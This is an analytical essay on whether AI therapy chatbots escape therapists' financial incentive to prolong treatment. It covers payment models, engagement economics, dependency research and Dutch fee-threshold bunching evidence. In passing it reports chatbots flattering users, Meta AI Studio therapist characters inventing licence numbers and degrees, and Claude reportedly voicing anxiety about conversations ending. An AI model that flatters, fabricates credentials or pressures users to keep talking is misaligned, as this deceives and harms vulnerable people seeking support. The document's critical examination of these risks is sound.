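# AI therapy tools and the incentive to keep clients dependent: the argument and the evidence

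## Who makes the argument, and what it says

Psychotherapists usually charge by the session, so they earn more when a client stays than when the client recovers and leaves. They may also come to enjoy being needed, believed, and deferred to about what a client's life means. A chatbot needs no income and gains nothing from admiration, so, according to the argument, it will not prolong treatment for money or use it to gain power over the client.

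People who make this argument need not think badly of most therapists, because the first half of their case is about a financial incentive. Such an incentive exists when one course of action would bring in more income than another, whether or not anyone acts on it. Opponents of the argument answer that companies run nearly all chatbots, and that these companies have rent to pay and may do best when users never leave.

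### Therapy by the hour, support by chatbot

Therapy usually consists of one session of 45 or 50 minutes each week, according to Marginal Revolution's *Why even ‘perfect’ AI therapy may be structurally doomed* (2026). The few patients in classical psychoanalysis may attend for three to five hours a week, and intensive outpatient or residential programmes can take up one or two dozen hours, mostly in groups. Therapists limit the relationship in other ways too. According to a reviewer in The New Atlantis, they see patients in a set place at a set time, stay reserved, and avoid also treating the patient's mother or husband.

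Under fee-for-service, the client or an insurer pays for each session. A salaried therapist in a hospital or public clinic gets the same pay whether or not a given client comes back, so the argument is much weaker there. Most therapy also doesn't last long. *In Therapy Forever?* (2012), a New York Times article by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, cites a 2010 study in which 42 percent of people in therapy used three to ten visits and one in nine had more than twenty. Mad in America's *Everyone should be in therapy* reports that Australians who got therapy through Better Access, a public scheme, went to more than five sessions on average. Only a minority of clients stay in therapy for a very long time, but they take up a disproportionately large share of therapists' hours.

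The counselling profession recognises that therapists may be tempted to keep clients too long. The American Counseling Association's code tells counsellors to end the relationship once the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. An ethics textbook read by trainees in the helping professions warns that some therapists find this difficult because of "financial or emotional needs", which is more or less the whole case against the human therapist. A commenter at the newsletter thefirstseal quotes both passages.

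The code is meant to prevent *dependency*, which is reliance on a therapist or chatbot that goes beyond what helps the person and is hard to give up. *Sidestepping the Dependency Dance in Psychotherapy* gives an example from practice of a therapist who answers messages on a 24- or 48-hour schedule and a client who, without an emergency, keeps trying to make contact sooner and has no intention of slowing down. Some reliance is an ordinary part of treatment, and psychoanalysts hold that they can explore it with the patient and overcome it. A psychiatrist writing for KevinMD (2014) tells patients that the aim is to become obsolete in their lives, but does not promise how long that will take. A sceptic could object that a therapist can have this aim and still charge for a great many sessions.

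An AI support tool is any chatbot that someone uses for emotional or mental health support, whether or not its makers intended that use. Three kinds are relevant here.

A general assistant is an all-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its makers sell it for uses such as work and study, but people also bring their troubles to it.

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend or partner, so the product is attachment. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users were furious and some seemed traumatised, according to OnlySky's *That was fast*. Characters that users build can also pose as clinicians. A reporter for 404 Media spent weeks talking to therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio, and most of them gave invented licence numbers and degrees when pressed for credentials.

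A purpose-built therapy tool is a chatbot designed to deliver psychological treatment or support. Ash, from the startup Slingshot AI, is a commercial example. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed another, Therabot, which is not on the market.

The makers of these products earn money in different ways, and Therabot's makers do not sell it at all. A claim about "AI therapy" in general can therefore be true of only some products, and much of the disagreement comes from people who have different products in mind.

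### The critics of therapy

People suspected therapists' motives long before chatbots existed. In the early 1930s Sándor Ferenczi, a disciple of Freud, admitted in his diary that analysts sat comfortably smoking cigars while their patients lay in misery. Time's *The Shrink Has No Clothes* notes that Jeffrey Masson, a former archivist of Freud's papers, quoted extensively from that diary in *Against Therapy* (1988) and readily acknowledged that others had made similar criticisms before him.

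In passages quoted in *An archive of the misdemeanours of psychotherapy* (1989), the psychologist Nico Cloete's review of the book, Masson writes of a profession that "profits from other people's misery", counts the imbalance of power among its harms, and looks forward to its abolition. The bookseller Awesome Books puts his point about fees more exactly, writing that he thought the financial side of the relationship between therapist and client was open to corruption.

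Most of Masson's book, though, is about power. In the debate over therapy, *power-seeking* means a helper seeking more influence over a client than the treatment needs. (AI safety researchers use the term for an AI system acquiring resources or control.) One of Masson's cases is John Rosen, an American psychiatrist who taught that the therapist must use cunning and seductiveness to uncover the patient's secrets. Rosen surrendered a medical licence in 1983, facing more than 100 accusations.

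Cloete was sympathetic but thought Masson's argument failed. Masson had set out to show that therapy is harmful by nature, but had mostly collected cases of monstrous therapists. Every profession has such people, and a catalogue of them doesn't show how common abuse is among ordinary practitioners. Cloete would have preferred a study of how therapists came to charge so much for what they offer, and why the profession was so slow to police itself. Masson suggested well-informed friends as a replacement for therapy, which Cloete dismissed as naive romanticism.

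The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz had criticized therapy on different grounds ten years earlier. In *The Myth of Psychotherapy* (1978), he argued that therapy is a kind of persuasion, closer to religion and rhetoric than to medicine, and that the medical label hides this. He objected to coercion and false medical authority but not to a fee that two adults freely agree on, so critics who blame the fee cannot easily cite him for support.

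Alpert's 2012 article deals most directly with therapy that never ends. Alpert wrote that therapy can become "a dead-end relationship" for the one patient in nine who has more than twenty sessions. Traditional therapists saw patients for an average of 22 sessions before concluding that nothing was improving, and only 12 percent of them then referred the patient to someone else. Alpert also cited a study of nearly 2,000 people in which 88 percent improved after one session and 62 percent after twelve. This is weaker evidence against long therapy than it seems, because people who recover quickly tend to leave quickly, so the patients still in therapy at session twelve are the harder cases.

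Alpert says treatments run long because therapists are reluctant to admit defeat. He is faulting their pride or technique, and the same criticism would apply to a therapist on a salary. Therapists argued over the article, and some defended open-ended work. A writer at HuffPost noted that Freud had himself raised the question of length and had tried a faster method, but was not much impressed by the results.

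Alpert (2025), in *AI therapy isn't getting better. Therapists are just failing*, applies an old complaint about therapists to chatbots. He argues that therapists drifted into nodding and reassurance, patients learned to expect no more, and chatbots now supply the same thing on a large scale. He writes that a bad therapist can waste years of a client's life, while a chatbot can waste thousands of lives every day. He recommends a human therapist who asks hard questions.

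Abigail Shrier comes closest to making the financial part of the argument. Her book *Bad Therapy* (2024) blames the spread of therapy for much of the decline in young people's mental health. According to a reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, she also points to profit motives that drive counsellors to keep healthy people in treatment. The reviewer thinks this is unfair because most counsellors are probably trying to help within the system that trained them. But a financial incentive can shape a system even if the people in it mean well, so the objection answers only the claim that counsellors are greedy. The reviewer's stronger objection is that Shrier largely interviewed experts who supported her thesis and people who had bad experiences of therapy. Shrier does not recommend software as an alternative, and her advice to parents includes fewer gadgets.

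### The first computer therapists

The idea that a machine might do better than a person has a separate history, which begins with ELIZA, a program published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. ELIZA imitated a non-directive therapist by turning whatever the user typed into a question. Weizenbaum was horrified that people confided in it, and he spent much of the rest of his life warning against giving such work to computers.

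Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had briefly worked with Weizenbaum, took the opposite view. The same year, *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*, a four-page note by Colby, Watt and Gilbert, described a program for treating patients. In the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (2020), Pamela McCorduck, who worked at Stanford at the time, recounts the quarrel that followed. Weizenbaum held that humans, not machines, should listen to people's troubles. Colby replied that nobody was listening, since patients in state hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month if they were lucky. He argued that a program they could use at any time would be better, whatever its faults. McCorduck sided with Colby. She had watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist respond to the program's questions about his family by beginning to type intimate worries about his wife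 and children.

Colby came close to the present argument in a remark reported second-hand in Margaret Boden's history *Mind as Machine*. He reportedly said that the computer does not burn out, "look down on you or try to have sex with you". Contempt and sexual exploitation are abuses of power, and the remark does not mention fees. He made a milder version of the point in *Depression Therapy on PC*, when the columnist Lawrence Magid interviewed him about Overcoming Depression, a program Colby sold for home computers. Colby said that a human doctor is in control, whereas users could laugh at the program's mistakes. The program made many mistakes. For example, when Magid typed that he would feel better if he were thin, it asked him why he was thin.

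Colby told Magid that 90 percent of people with mental health problems never saw a professional, because of the expense and the stigma. His own program cost $200, later $99, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kenneth M. Colby; Psychiatrist Was Computer Therapy Pioneer* (2001). Because customers paid once, its maker earned no more from someone who relied on it for a year than from someone who felt better in a week.

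Later programs ran over the internet. A psychiatry column in The Hospitalist described online therapy as "immune to the fatigue, illness, boredom, or exploitation" that can occur in a relationship with a human therapist. The column was describing structured courses of modules and exercises, which are very different from a chatbot that will discuss anything at any hour.

### The new defenders, and the case against them

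By 2025 machines could hold a conversation, and the two lines of thought were combined. Pirate Wires (2025), a technology and politics outlet, published a defence of AI therapy soon after Illinois had banned it. The article opens with two complaints about the critics. The first is that they treat chatting with ChatGPT and using a specially programmed tool as the same thing, though ChatGPT is far more likely to affirm whatever the user says. The second is that they assume contemporary therapy is "healthy or good to begin with". Unlike Masson and Alpert, the article uses an attack on therapy to defend the chatbot. But its opening attack is on the quality of therapy, and neither complaint mentions the therapist's fee. The argument about motives combines a suspicion of profit from Masson and Shrier, a distrust of the therapist's power from Masson and Colby, and a preference for software from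 Colby and his successors.

The Pirate Wires author was answering C. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association interviewed in Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist*. Wright makes the argument against chatbots rather than therapists, saying that chatbots use unconditional validation to hold on to users "for as long as possible because that's the business model". A therapist, by contrast, is supposed to point out when a client's thinking or behaviour is doing harm.

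*Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product, which companies measure in messages, minutes or return visits. Engagement design means features or training that a company chooses because they raise engagement. High engagement isn't necessarily bad, since a tool can't help people who don't use it, and Wright observes that most people who download a mental health app use it once and abandon it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A study in Science, as summarised by Loyola University Chicago, found that chatbots affirmed users 50 percent more often than human observers did, even when the conversation involved manipulation or deception.

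Wright's full position is narrower than the often-repeated quotation suggests. The sentence about the business model refers to chatbots not designed as therapists that people use that way, mainly general assistants. Wright distinguishes these from purpose-built tools, a distinction the Pirate Wires author accuses critics of missing. Wright also looks forward to a tested and regulated chatbot, and names Therabot as an example.

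The psychiatrist Allen Frances makes a broader argument. In *Warning* (2025), an article for the British Journal of Psychiatry, he wrote that engagement is the top priority for chatbots and that their makers are rewarded for usage rather than for the safety or quality of the therapy. He says many chatbots are free because companies want data and are "eager to hook users now" to win market share later. He expects some users to become addicted and human contact to decline. He also sees merit in the technology, and wrote that the chatbot sessions he had reviewed were all good and some were brilliant. He acknowledges that his opinions and predictions rest mostly on intuition and experience, so the article is better evidence of what an eminent psychiatrist fears than of how any company trains its models.

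Some critics make the argument without reference to profit. Marginal Revolution presents the view that AI therapy is too plentiful and too cheap, whereas psychotherapy has always worked within a limited frame. A writer in Psychiatric Times (2026) similarly warns against a client turning to a chatbot for reassurance whenever they feel discomfort. Damage's *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (2025) makes the complaint about Therabot, whose trial participants messaged it in the middle of the night about insomnia. Its designers counted that as a benefit, and Wright also imagines a good chatbot calming someone at two in the morning, when no therapist will answer the phone. The Damage article argues that a patient who learns that help is always available will find it harder to come to terms with reality. If that is right, a chatbot could make people dependent even if nobody profited from it.

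The people who warn against chatbots also have incentives. Wright works for an association of psychologists, and Frances calls AI "an existential threat to our profession" and advises therapists on how to survive it. In *The hard problem of AI therapy*, the essay on too much availability, the therapist whitmanic admits to having "every psychic and material incentive" to reject AI therapy.

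## The incentive argument, premise by premise

The case for the AI counsellor has four premises:

1. Paid therapists gain from longer treatment.
2. They act on that gain.
3. AI support tools have no such gain behind them.
4. Without such a gain, a helper does not foster dependency.

The conclusion that an AI support tool is safer than a paid therapist in this one respect depends on all four premises. If therapists don't act on the incentive to keep clients dependent, a chatbot is no safer for lacking it. If the chatbot's maker also profits from long use, the client is still relying on someone with that incentive. And if people come to depend even on helpers who gain nothing from it, removing the incentive may not protect them.

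### What ten more sessions are worth

The best case for the first premise is arithmetic. Suppose a therapist charges $150 a session, and a client who has recovered stays for ten more. If the therapist has empty slots, those sessions bring in an extra $1,500. The price is plausible, since many American therapists charge up to $200 or more an hour, according to Fortune (2025).

Now suppose the therapist has a waiting list. Someone else would take the slot at the same fee, so the therapist earns $1,500 either way and gains almost nothing by keeping the recovered client. What remains is convenience, because a familiar client needs no intake interview. In general:

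gain from staying = extra sessions × (fee − what the same hour would otherwise earn)

If the slot would stand empty for three weeks before a new client started, for example, the gain would be $450.

A clinician can also lose income by keeping a client in therapy. In 2003, *Financial Disincentives for the Provision of Psychotherapy* compared what American psychiatrists charged for different kinds of work. An hour with one psychotherapy session brought in $107.60 (40.9 percent) less than an hour with three short medication visits. A psychiatrist with enough medication patients to fill the hour would therefore have earned less by providing therapy. Most therapists cannot prescribe, so they do not face that choice.

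Many therapists have waiting lists. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 60 percent of therapists were taking no new patients, and an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in 2025. Psychiatric Times reports that 137 million Americans lived in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals in December 2025. A large share of therapists may therefore gain little financially from keeping a recovered client.

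But not everyone waiting can pay the full fee. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed could not afford $200 and also turned down a reduced rate from an online platform. If the next person in line can pay only $100, the therapist in the example still gains $500 from ten more sessions with the client who pays $150. New or expensive therapists may also have unfilled hours while nearby clinics turn people away. The first premise is true of therapists who charge by the session and have hours to fill, but it is much weaker for the rest.

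### From a gain to longer treatment

Health economists have a simple way of describing how a gain might affect treatment. Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2021), in *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock*, model a provider who cares about two things:

provider's utility = benefit the provider believes patients receive + α × net income

The weight α is how much the provider cares about money, and it is zero for a pure altruist. Suppose the provider charges a flat hourly fee that exceeds the cost of the hour. If α is above zero, the provider does best to continue somewhat past the point where they believe more treatment does any good, because the income makes up for the lack of benefit. Treatment gets longer as α increases.

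The model also allows for honest error, which is probably closer to what critics of therapy have in mind. It distinguishes the benefit the provider perceives from the benefit the patient gets. Overtreatment occurs when treatment lasts longer than a fully informed patient would choose and the extra time does not improve the patient's health. A provider can overtreat while sincerely believing that the extra treatment helps. No blood test shows that therapy is finished, so a therapist can easily believe that a client needs another few months. A therapist with empty slots also has a reason not to question that belief.

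Conscience and a professional code discourage therapists from prolonging treatment unnecessarily. Clients can also leave when they like, and those who recover quickly may recommend the therapist to friends. Long treatment does not prove a financial motive either. Douven and colleagues found that Dutch institutions with salaried staff lengthened treatment by 8 percent when patient numbers fell, with no better results. All this is compatible with the premise, which is that payment by the session adds to therapists' other reasons for continuing treatment. Testing that premise requires comparing therapists who are paid in different ways.

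### Who earns what when the client stays

The third premise looks strongest for a chatbot with a flat subscription. Someone who pays $20 a month for a general assistant pays the same whether they talk to it for one hour or a hundred, so the maker earns nothing from an extra hour. But therapists and chatbot makers also earn money in several other ways, and they can gain much more or less from an extra hour than from an extra month.

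| Payment scheme | Who receives the money | Value of one more hour of use | Value of one more month of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per session | Therapist | The fee, minus what the hour would otherwise earn | About four times that, with weekly sessions |
| Salary | Therapist | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Therapy platform subscription | Platform, which pays the therapist | Platform: no extra income, and a cost if it pays the therapist by the hour. Therapist: an hour's pay | Platform: the subscription, minus the therapist's pay. Therapist: pay for the hours worked |
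| Flat AI subscription | Maker | A small loss, because computing costs money | The monthly price, minus computing costs |
| Advertising | Maker | Income from any ads shown, minus computing costs | A month of ad income, plus a chance that the user later subscribes |
| Payment by employer or insurer | Therapist or maker | A fee if the contract pays by use; a small loss if it pays a fixed sum | More fees, or a better chance that the client renews a fixed contract |
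| Free academic tool | Research team, through grants | No income, and a small computing cost | No income, but more data for the study |

On a therapy platform, the company and the therapist can have conflicting financial interests in the same client. BetterHelp sells online therapy by subscription, at $70 to $100 a week. Nearly all its income comes from users. Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health reports slower growth, offers cautious 2026 outlook* puts its revenue for the year at $950 million, only $13 million of it from insurance. One therapist's review, Glassdoor's *Pay based on pay rate scale* (2024), describes pay that starts at $30 an hour and rises by $5 with every five additional hours, up to $70. If that is accurate, the company does best from a subscriber who keeps paying but seldom books a session, while the therapist wants the client to book every week. A single anonymous review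 is weak evidence for the pay scale, but the same conflict would arise on any platform that charges clients a flat subscription and pays therapists by the hour.

An insurer has an incentive to fund too little treatment, so it may want a client to stop too soon even if nobody has a reason to keep the client using an AI tool. In Truthdig's *AI's Threat to Mental Health Care*, Brianna Reinhold, who owns three therapy centres in Arizona, says Blue Cross Blue Shield demanded $298,000 back for sessions it judged medically unnecessary. Some of her clients also received letters offering three sessions on the insurer's AI platform with no copay. Reinhold is in a dispute with the company, so this is one party's account. But an insurer can expect to save money by moving a client from a therapist to software, whether or not the client is ready to stop therapy.

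Suppose an hour of conversation on a flat AI subscription costs the maker 50 cents in computing, another invented figure. A subscriber who pays $20 and talks for four hours a month costs the maker $2, leaving $18. One who pays the same and talks for two hours a day costs about $30, so the maker loses about $10. The maker would be better off that month if the heavy user talked less.

But the maker does not want either customer to cancel if that customer would otherwise be profitable. If the light user recovers but keeps the subscription for ten more months, the maker earns an extra $180, far less than the therapist's $1,500. However, a therapist with a waiting list can fill a vacant slot, while a chatbot can usually serve new customers without anyone leaving. A cancellation therefore costs the chatbot's maker money even when demand is high.

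Recovery does not always lead to cancellation. Someone who used a general assistant during a divorce may keep it afterwards for spreadsheets, in which case the maker loses nothing when the person feels better. A companion app is more likely to lose a customer who finds friends, and a purpose-built therapy tool may lose one who gets well. The incentive argument is therefore weaker for general assistants sold by subscription than for products people buy only for company or support.

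With advertising, the heavy user who lost the company money under the subscription becomes more profitable than the light user. If ads bring in $1 for each hour of use and computing still costs 50 cents, a person who talks for two hours a day earns the company about $30 a month, and one who talks for four hours a month earns it $2.

Not every minute of use can carry an ad. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out ads in ChatGPT conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence, significant mental health distress, grief or loneliness. If the company's systems recognise such a conversation, the company pays for the computing but earns no ad income from it. The company can still benefit indirectly if the same person comes back the next day with a question that can carry ads, such as one about headphones.

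An economic model of chatbots and AI search shows how an hour without ads can pay. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, assume that every reply costs the company a sum κ to compute. The immediate payoffs are:

- reply with an ad: (chance that the user engages × ad revenue) − κ
- reply without an ad: −κ

Counting only a single reply, the company always does better to show the ad. But over time, good ad-free replies make users more likely to return and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive some away. The company should therefore show an ad only when the income from it exceeds the long-run value of leaving it out. In the model, a subscriber never leaves and is worth (p − κₛ) / (1 − β), where p is the price, κₛ the computing cost and β the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. If the price is $20 a month, the computing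 cost is $2 and β is 0.95, a subscriber is worth $360.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies have good reason to look after the user's experience, especially when users can easily switch to rivals. This gives defenders of chatbots some support, but the model tracks only a user's experience of ad-free replies, exposure to ads and subscription status, not whether the user is better off. A user who stays because the tool helps is worth as much to the company as one who stays because they cannot give it up.

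Wright, in Scientific American, argued that the business model is to blame for chatbots that hold on to their users. A review of digital treatments for behavioural addictions, *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026), finds that subscriptions, employer contracts and the sale of data often put engagement ahead of reducing harm. A defender could point instead to a free academic tool such as Therabot, which has no revenue to protect, although its developers hope for a trial that shows it working. The third premise is true of a tool like that but false of a chatbot that earns more with every minute of use. A flat subscription falls in between, because the maker has no reason to prolong a conversation but does have a reason to keep the customer.

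### The maker, the training and the model

People on both sides often run together three things: the maker's interest, the objective of the training and any motive of the model itself.

The maker's interest is whatever brings the company money or standing. The training objective is the measure developers tried to raise in training the model, such as people's ratings of its replies. A motive of the model's own would be a lasting tendency to pursue some aim, such as keeping a conversation going, even when nobody had asked it to.

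A developer's financial incentives can differ from what it trains its model to do. A company that depends on advertising could train its model only for accuracy, while a charity could train one on users' ratings and produce a model that flatters them, because people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models after users complained of excessive validation. Vecchione and colleagues note that, by the company's own account, it had not treated this as a safety concern serious enough to block the launch. The episode is evidence of poor priorities in testing but not, by itself, evidence that anyone set out to make users dependent.

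Defenders say that a chatbot has no rent to pay, but this is a point about the model and does not show that the maker has no interest in keeping users. Wright argues from the maker's interest to a conclusion about how the software behaves. That step also needs support, from training records or tests of the chatbot.

It is harder to say whether a model could have a motive of its own. John Maier takes the possibility seriously in *What Is It Like to Be an AI Therapist?*, a Psychology Today essay reposted on QOSHE. He argues that a therapist should have some equanimity about the session itself. A client leaving early or not turning up is regrettable but should not make the therapist anxious. When Maier questioned Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, about its emotional life, it repeatedly reported anxiety that he would end the conversation, because the end meant "nothingness" for it.

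Maier proposes to take such reports more or less at face value, while allowing for error. That is generous, since Maier says it took some time to make clear to Claude what he was asking, and a model that has learned from human writing can convincingly describe a fear of the end without having it. The report is therefore weak evidence about what Claude feels, but the standard does not depend on feelings. Researchers can check whether a chatbot lets people leave when they say goodbye, and one that pleads with them to stay fails as a therapist whether or not it feels any anxiety.

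Maier accepts that human therapists sometimes prolong conversations too, but thinks AI systems are far more single-minded about it. The therapist with empty slots in the earlier example has a financial reason to be uneasy when a client leaves. On Maier's account, a chatbot could have the same unease with no money at stake, so the absence of a fee would not show that it has no incentive to keep clients.

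### Power over one client and over many

The same distinction applies to the argument about power. A program has no sexual interest in the client, as Colby reportedly pointed out, and it has no vanity either.

A training objective can give a model more influence over users than they need, even if nobody sought that influence. If training rewards replies that users find wise and comforting, users may begin to defer to the model about their marriages or their jobs.

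The maker, meanwhile, gains influence over far more people than any private therapist could reach. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026), and advertisers can reach them in 89 countries. A small change in how the model talks about divorce or medication could affect more people in a day than a therapist meets in a lifetime.

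The maker may also hold what users have confided. The Ethics Centre's *Does your therapy bot really care about you?* warns that therapy bots can build psychological profiles and use them to target ads for mental health treatments. Companies could also sell the information to insurers, who might then raise premiums. Sensitive health data has become the main source of income for many free addiction apps, according to *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*. These warnings concern what the business model allows and do not show that any particular therapy tool sells its users' data.

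A defender can fairly answer that a therapist who seduces a client can ruin that person's life, while a company that sells users' profiles may do each of them only a little damage. A chatbot also leaves a written record, which could help expose misconduct that would stay hidden in a consulting room. But a record helps only if someone outside the company can see it and act. The Ethics Centre points out that a human psychologist in Australia answers to the Psychology Board, while responsibility for a therapy bot is less clear. Replacing the therapist with a chatbot removes the personal motives for abuse but gives a company with much wider reach a commercial interest in what the client says.

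### Dependency without a profit motive

Clients can become dependent on a helper even when it does nothing to encourage them, which is a problem for the fourth premise. The premise is still appealing because a helper with nothing to gain can tell a client that they no longer need help, and has no reason to invent new problems or discourage other friendships.

Josh Lipson, the therapist who writes as whitmanic, argues that too much availability would be a problem even with an ideal machine, one that understands people as well as the best therapist, does not flatter and keeps therapy apart from everything else. He expects it to fall short because therapy depends on the time between sessions, when clients try out what they have learned. The price and weekly schedule of human therapy force clients to take that time, and a $20 subscription removes both limits.

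Lipson's example is a capable but anxious person who asks a chatbot whether they handled an email badly. The answer is thoughtful and the person feels better. Ten minutes later they ask whether the recipient is angry, then ask for help with a follow-up, and then for a list of reasons why sending it does not make them a bad person. Each answer brings relief, so the person learns to ask whenever they feel uncertain. By the next day they tolerate uncertainty less well. The harm comes from how easily they can get another reply, even though every reply may have been good.

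This is clinical reasoning about a hypothetical user, and Lipson offers no data on how often it happens. Lipson also acknowledges that a chatbot may be a small improvement for someone who would otherwise get no therapy. If the mechanism is real, a free academic tool available at any hour could trigger it too.

Telephone helplines offer some evidence, because they were easy to reach and made no profit long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, a not-for-profit Australian helpline that is open 24 hours a day. Frequent callers, who rang at a rate of about 20 times a month, were 3 percent of all callers and made 60 percent of the calls. Lifeline had no wish to keep them on the phone, and its research foundation commissioned the study partly because their calls made it harder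 for others to get through.

In interviews with 19 frequent callers, the researchers identified some as "addicted callers", who rang out of habit and could not resist the urge. They concluded that anonymity and unlimited calls reinforced the behaviour. However, frequent callers also had serious mental and physical health problems, and 59 percent of those in a separate survey said they had rung because there was nobody else to talk to. Many may have needed a lot of help, so the 60 percent is not a measure of dependency. The study shows that a service can attract very heavy and habitual use even when its provider would prefer less of it. Because these callers spoke to human beings, the study does not show how a chatbot's manner affects people.

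Chatbot users may find emotional support without looking for it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that this often begins with an ordinary task. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it and receives a sympathetic answer. The experience is better than they expected, so they are more likely to take a personal problem to the chatbot next time. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely.

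Their main evidence is a study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The chatbot had not been told to act as an emotional supporter. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were 5.4 and 9.5 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics.

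A change in stated preferences is not the same as dependency, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they prefer may not match what they do. Someone who learns that a chatbot can help with a problem might reasonably want to use it again. The study also cannot separate the effect of routine use from that of commercial design, because the model was GPT-4o, a commercial product. Shi and colleagues think that the business model amplifies path dependence. Their argument that path dependence could occur without a business model is plausible, but testing it would require comparing tools built for different objectives.

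Design habits can have a similar effect. Human-like features are now so normal in chatbots that designers may not recognise them as an ethical problem, according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). A university team could give its tool a warm personality only because other chatbots have one, and users could become attached to it even if the team never intended that.

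These arguments defeat the fourth premise if it means that dependency cannot arise without a gain. A defender needs only the weaker claim that removing one cause of dependency lowers the risk when everything else stays the same. But the therapist's fee gives the therapist a reason to continue and the client a reason to stop. A cheap chatbot removes both reasons, so everything else does not stay the same. The incentive argument includes only the removal of the therapist's reason.

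A chatbot's maker could restore limits on its use. For frequent callers, Pirkis and colleagues proposed a dedicated worker and set calling times, and they found earlier trials in which restricting calls or assigning one worker showed promise. A chatbot could offer appointments or close for the night. Lipson doubts that companies would do this, because more use costs them almost nothing and customers will not pay extra for less access. The claim about cost is questionable. Zhang and colleagues treat the computing behind each reply as a substantial expense, so a maker that charges a flat subscription would save money by limiting its heaviest users, though it might lose those users to a rival without limits. A free academic tool has no subscription revenue to lose, so its developers could set strict hours without losing much money, but people in distress at night would then have to wait.

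## Do therapists treat for longer when it pays?

It is usually hard to test whether therapists prolong treatment for financial reasons, because the bills look the same whether they continue for the money or out of concern for the patient. The Dutch government unintentionally made this easier to test in 2008, when it introduced a new fee schedule for self-employed psychologists and psychiatrists who treat people with more serious conditions. These therapists had previously received a fixed fee for each visit. Under the new schedule, they received one fee for a whole course of treatment, and its size depended on how many minutes they recorded.

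The fee stayed flat for hours at a time and then jumped at 250, 800, 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 minutes. Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2014), in *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care*, give the average fees for treating depression:

| Minutes recorded | Fee |
|---|---|
| 250 to 799 | €1,038 |
| 800 to 1,799 | €2,050 |
| 1,800 to 2,999 | €3,703 |
| 3,000 to 5,999 | €6,374 |

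A therapist who stopped at 2,900 minutes earned €3,703. Another 100 minutes, or about two sessions, raised the fee by €2,671 to €6,374. The therapist could then work almost 50 more hours for no extra pay.

### How a gap in the records reveals a motive

If therapists ended treatment only when patients were ready, a chart of treatment lengths would be a smooth curve, because 800 minutes has no clinical significance. If some therapists prolonged treatment to reach the higher fee, too few treatments would end just before 800 minutes and too many just after. Economists call this pile-up *bunching*.

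Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca examined 1.4 million treatments from 2008 to 2010, comparing self-employed therapists with salaried therapists at large institutions. The institutions had annual budgets and provided about 90 percent of the care. Their staff recorded minutes in the same way but earned nothing extra at a threshold. The curve for self-employed therapists had large gaps before the thresholds and spikes after them, while the curve for the institutions was smooth. Bunching could also have a cause other than pay, such as a popular treatment programme that takes a little over 800 minutes, but that would have caused bunching at the institutions too.

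To measure the effect, they fitted a smooth curve to the self-employed therapists' treatments and counted the excess just past each threshold. For the one at 800 minutes:

share pushed over = actual share lasting 800 to 1,100 minutes − share the smooth curve predicts there

They also required each spike to be as large as the gap before it, since the extra treatments above a threshold must have come from below it. Across all diagnoses, therapists pushed 7.4 percent of treatments over the 800-minute threshold and 3.2 percent over the 1,800-minute one. The figure for 3,000 minutes was 0.7 percent, which could be due to chance. In the published version, Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2015) estimated that therapists prolonged 11 to 13 percent of treatments in total, which raised costs by 7 to 9 percent. Therapists prolonged these treatments by about 200 minutes on average, or roughly four sessions.

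Between thresholds, self-employed therapists had a reason to end treatment sooner, because another hour brought in no more money and they could have spent it on a new patient. In these ranges they treated patients for 2 to 7 percent less time than salaried staff did. In the 2014 version, treatment for people with depression of similar severity averaged 1,181 minutes with a self-employed therapist and 1,199 at an institution. Self-employed therapists therefore did not treat these patients for longer overall, but kept some who were near a threshold longer and let others go a little sooner.

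The evidence for shorter treatment is weaker than the evidence for bunching. Institutions see sicker people, and the difference in length was 22 percent before the researchers matched patients. Some of the difference that remained after matching may also reflect who the patients were. The records also can't show whether the shorter treatments were efficient or too short.

The bunching is hard to explain without financial incentives, but it may not always mean longer treatment. Therapists recorded their own minutes, and until 2014 insurers could see only which fee band a treatment fell into. A therapist who had treated a patient for 780 minutes could have recorded 800, which would defraud the insurer but not prolong the treatment. Some of the genuine extra sessions may also have helped patients, especially if the therapist would otherwise have stopped too early.

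The result is also hard to apply to therapists who charge by the session. They earn a little more with every visit, so the incentive to continue is always there and leaves no gap in the records. Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca had no data from before 2008, when self-employed therapists still charged by the visit, so they could not compare the two systems. Their study is strong evidence that therapists respond when two more sessions are worth thousands of euros, but a therapist who stands to gain one ordinary fee may behave differently.

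### Therapists who ignored the thresholds

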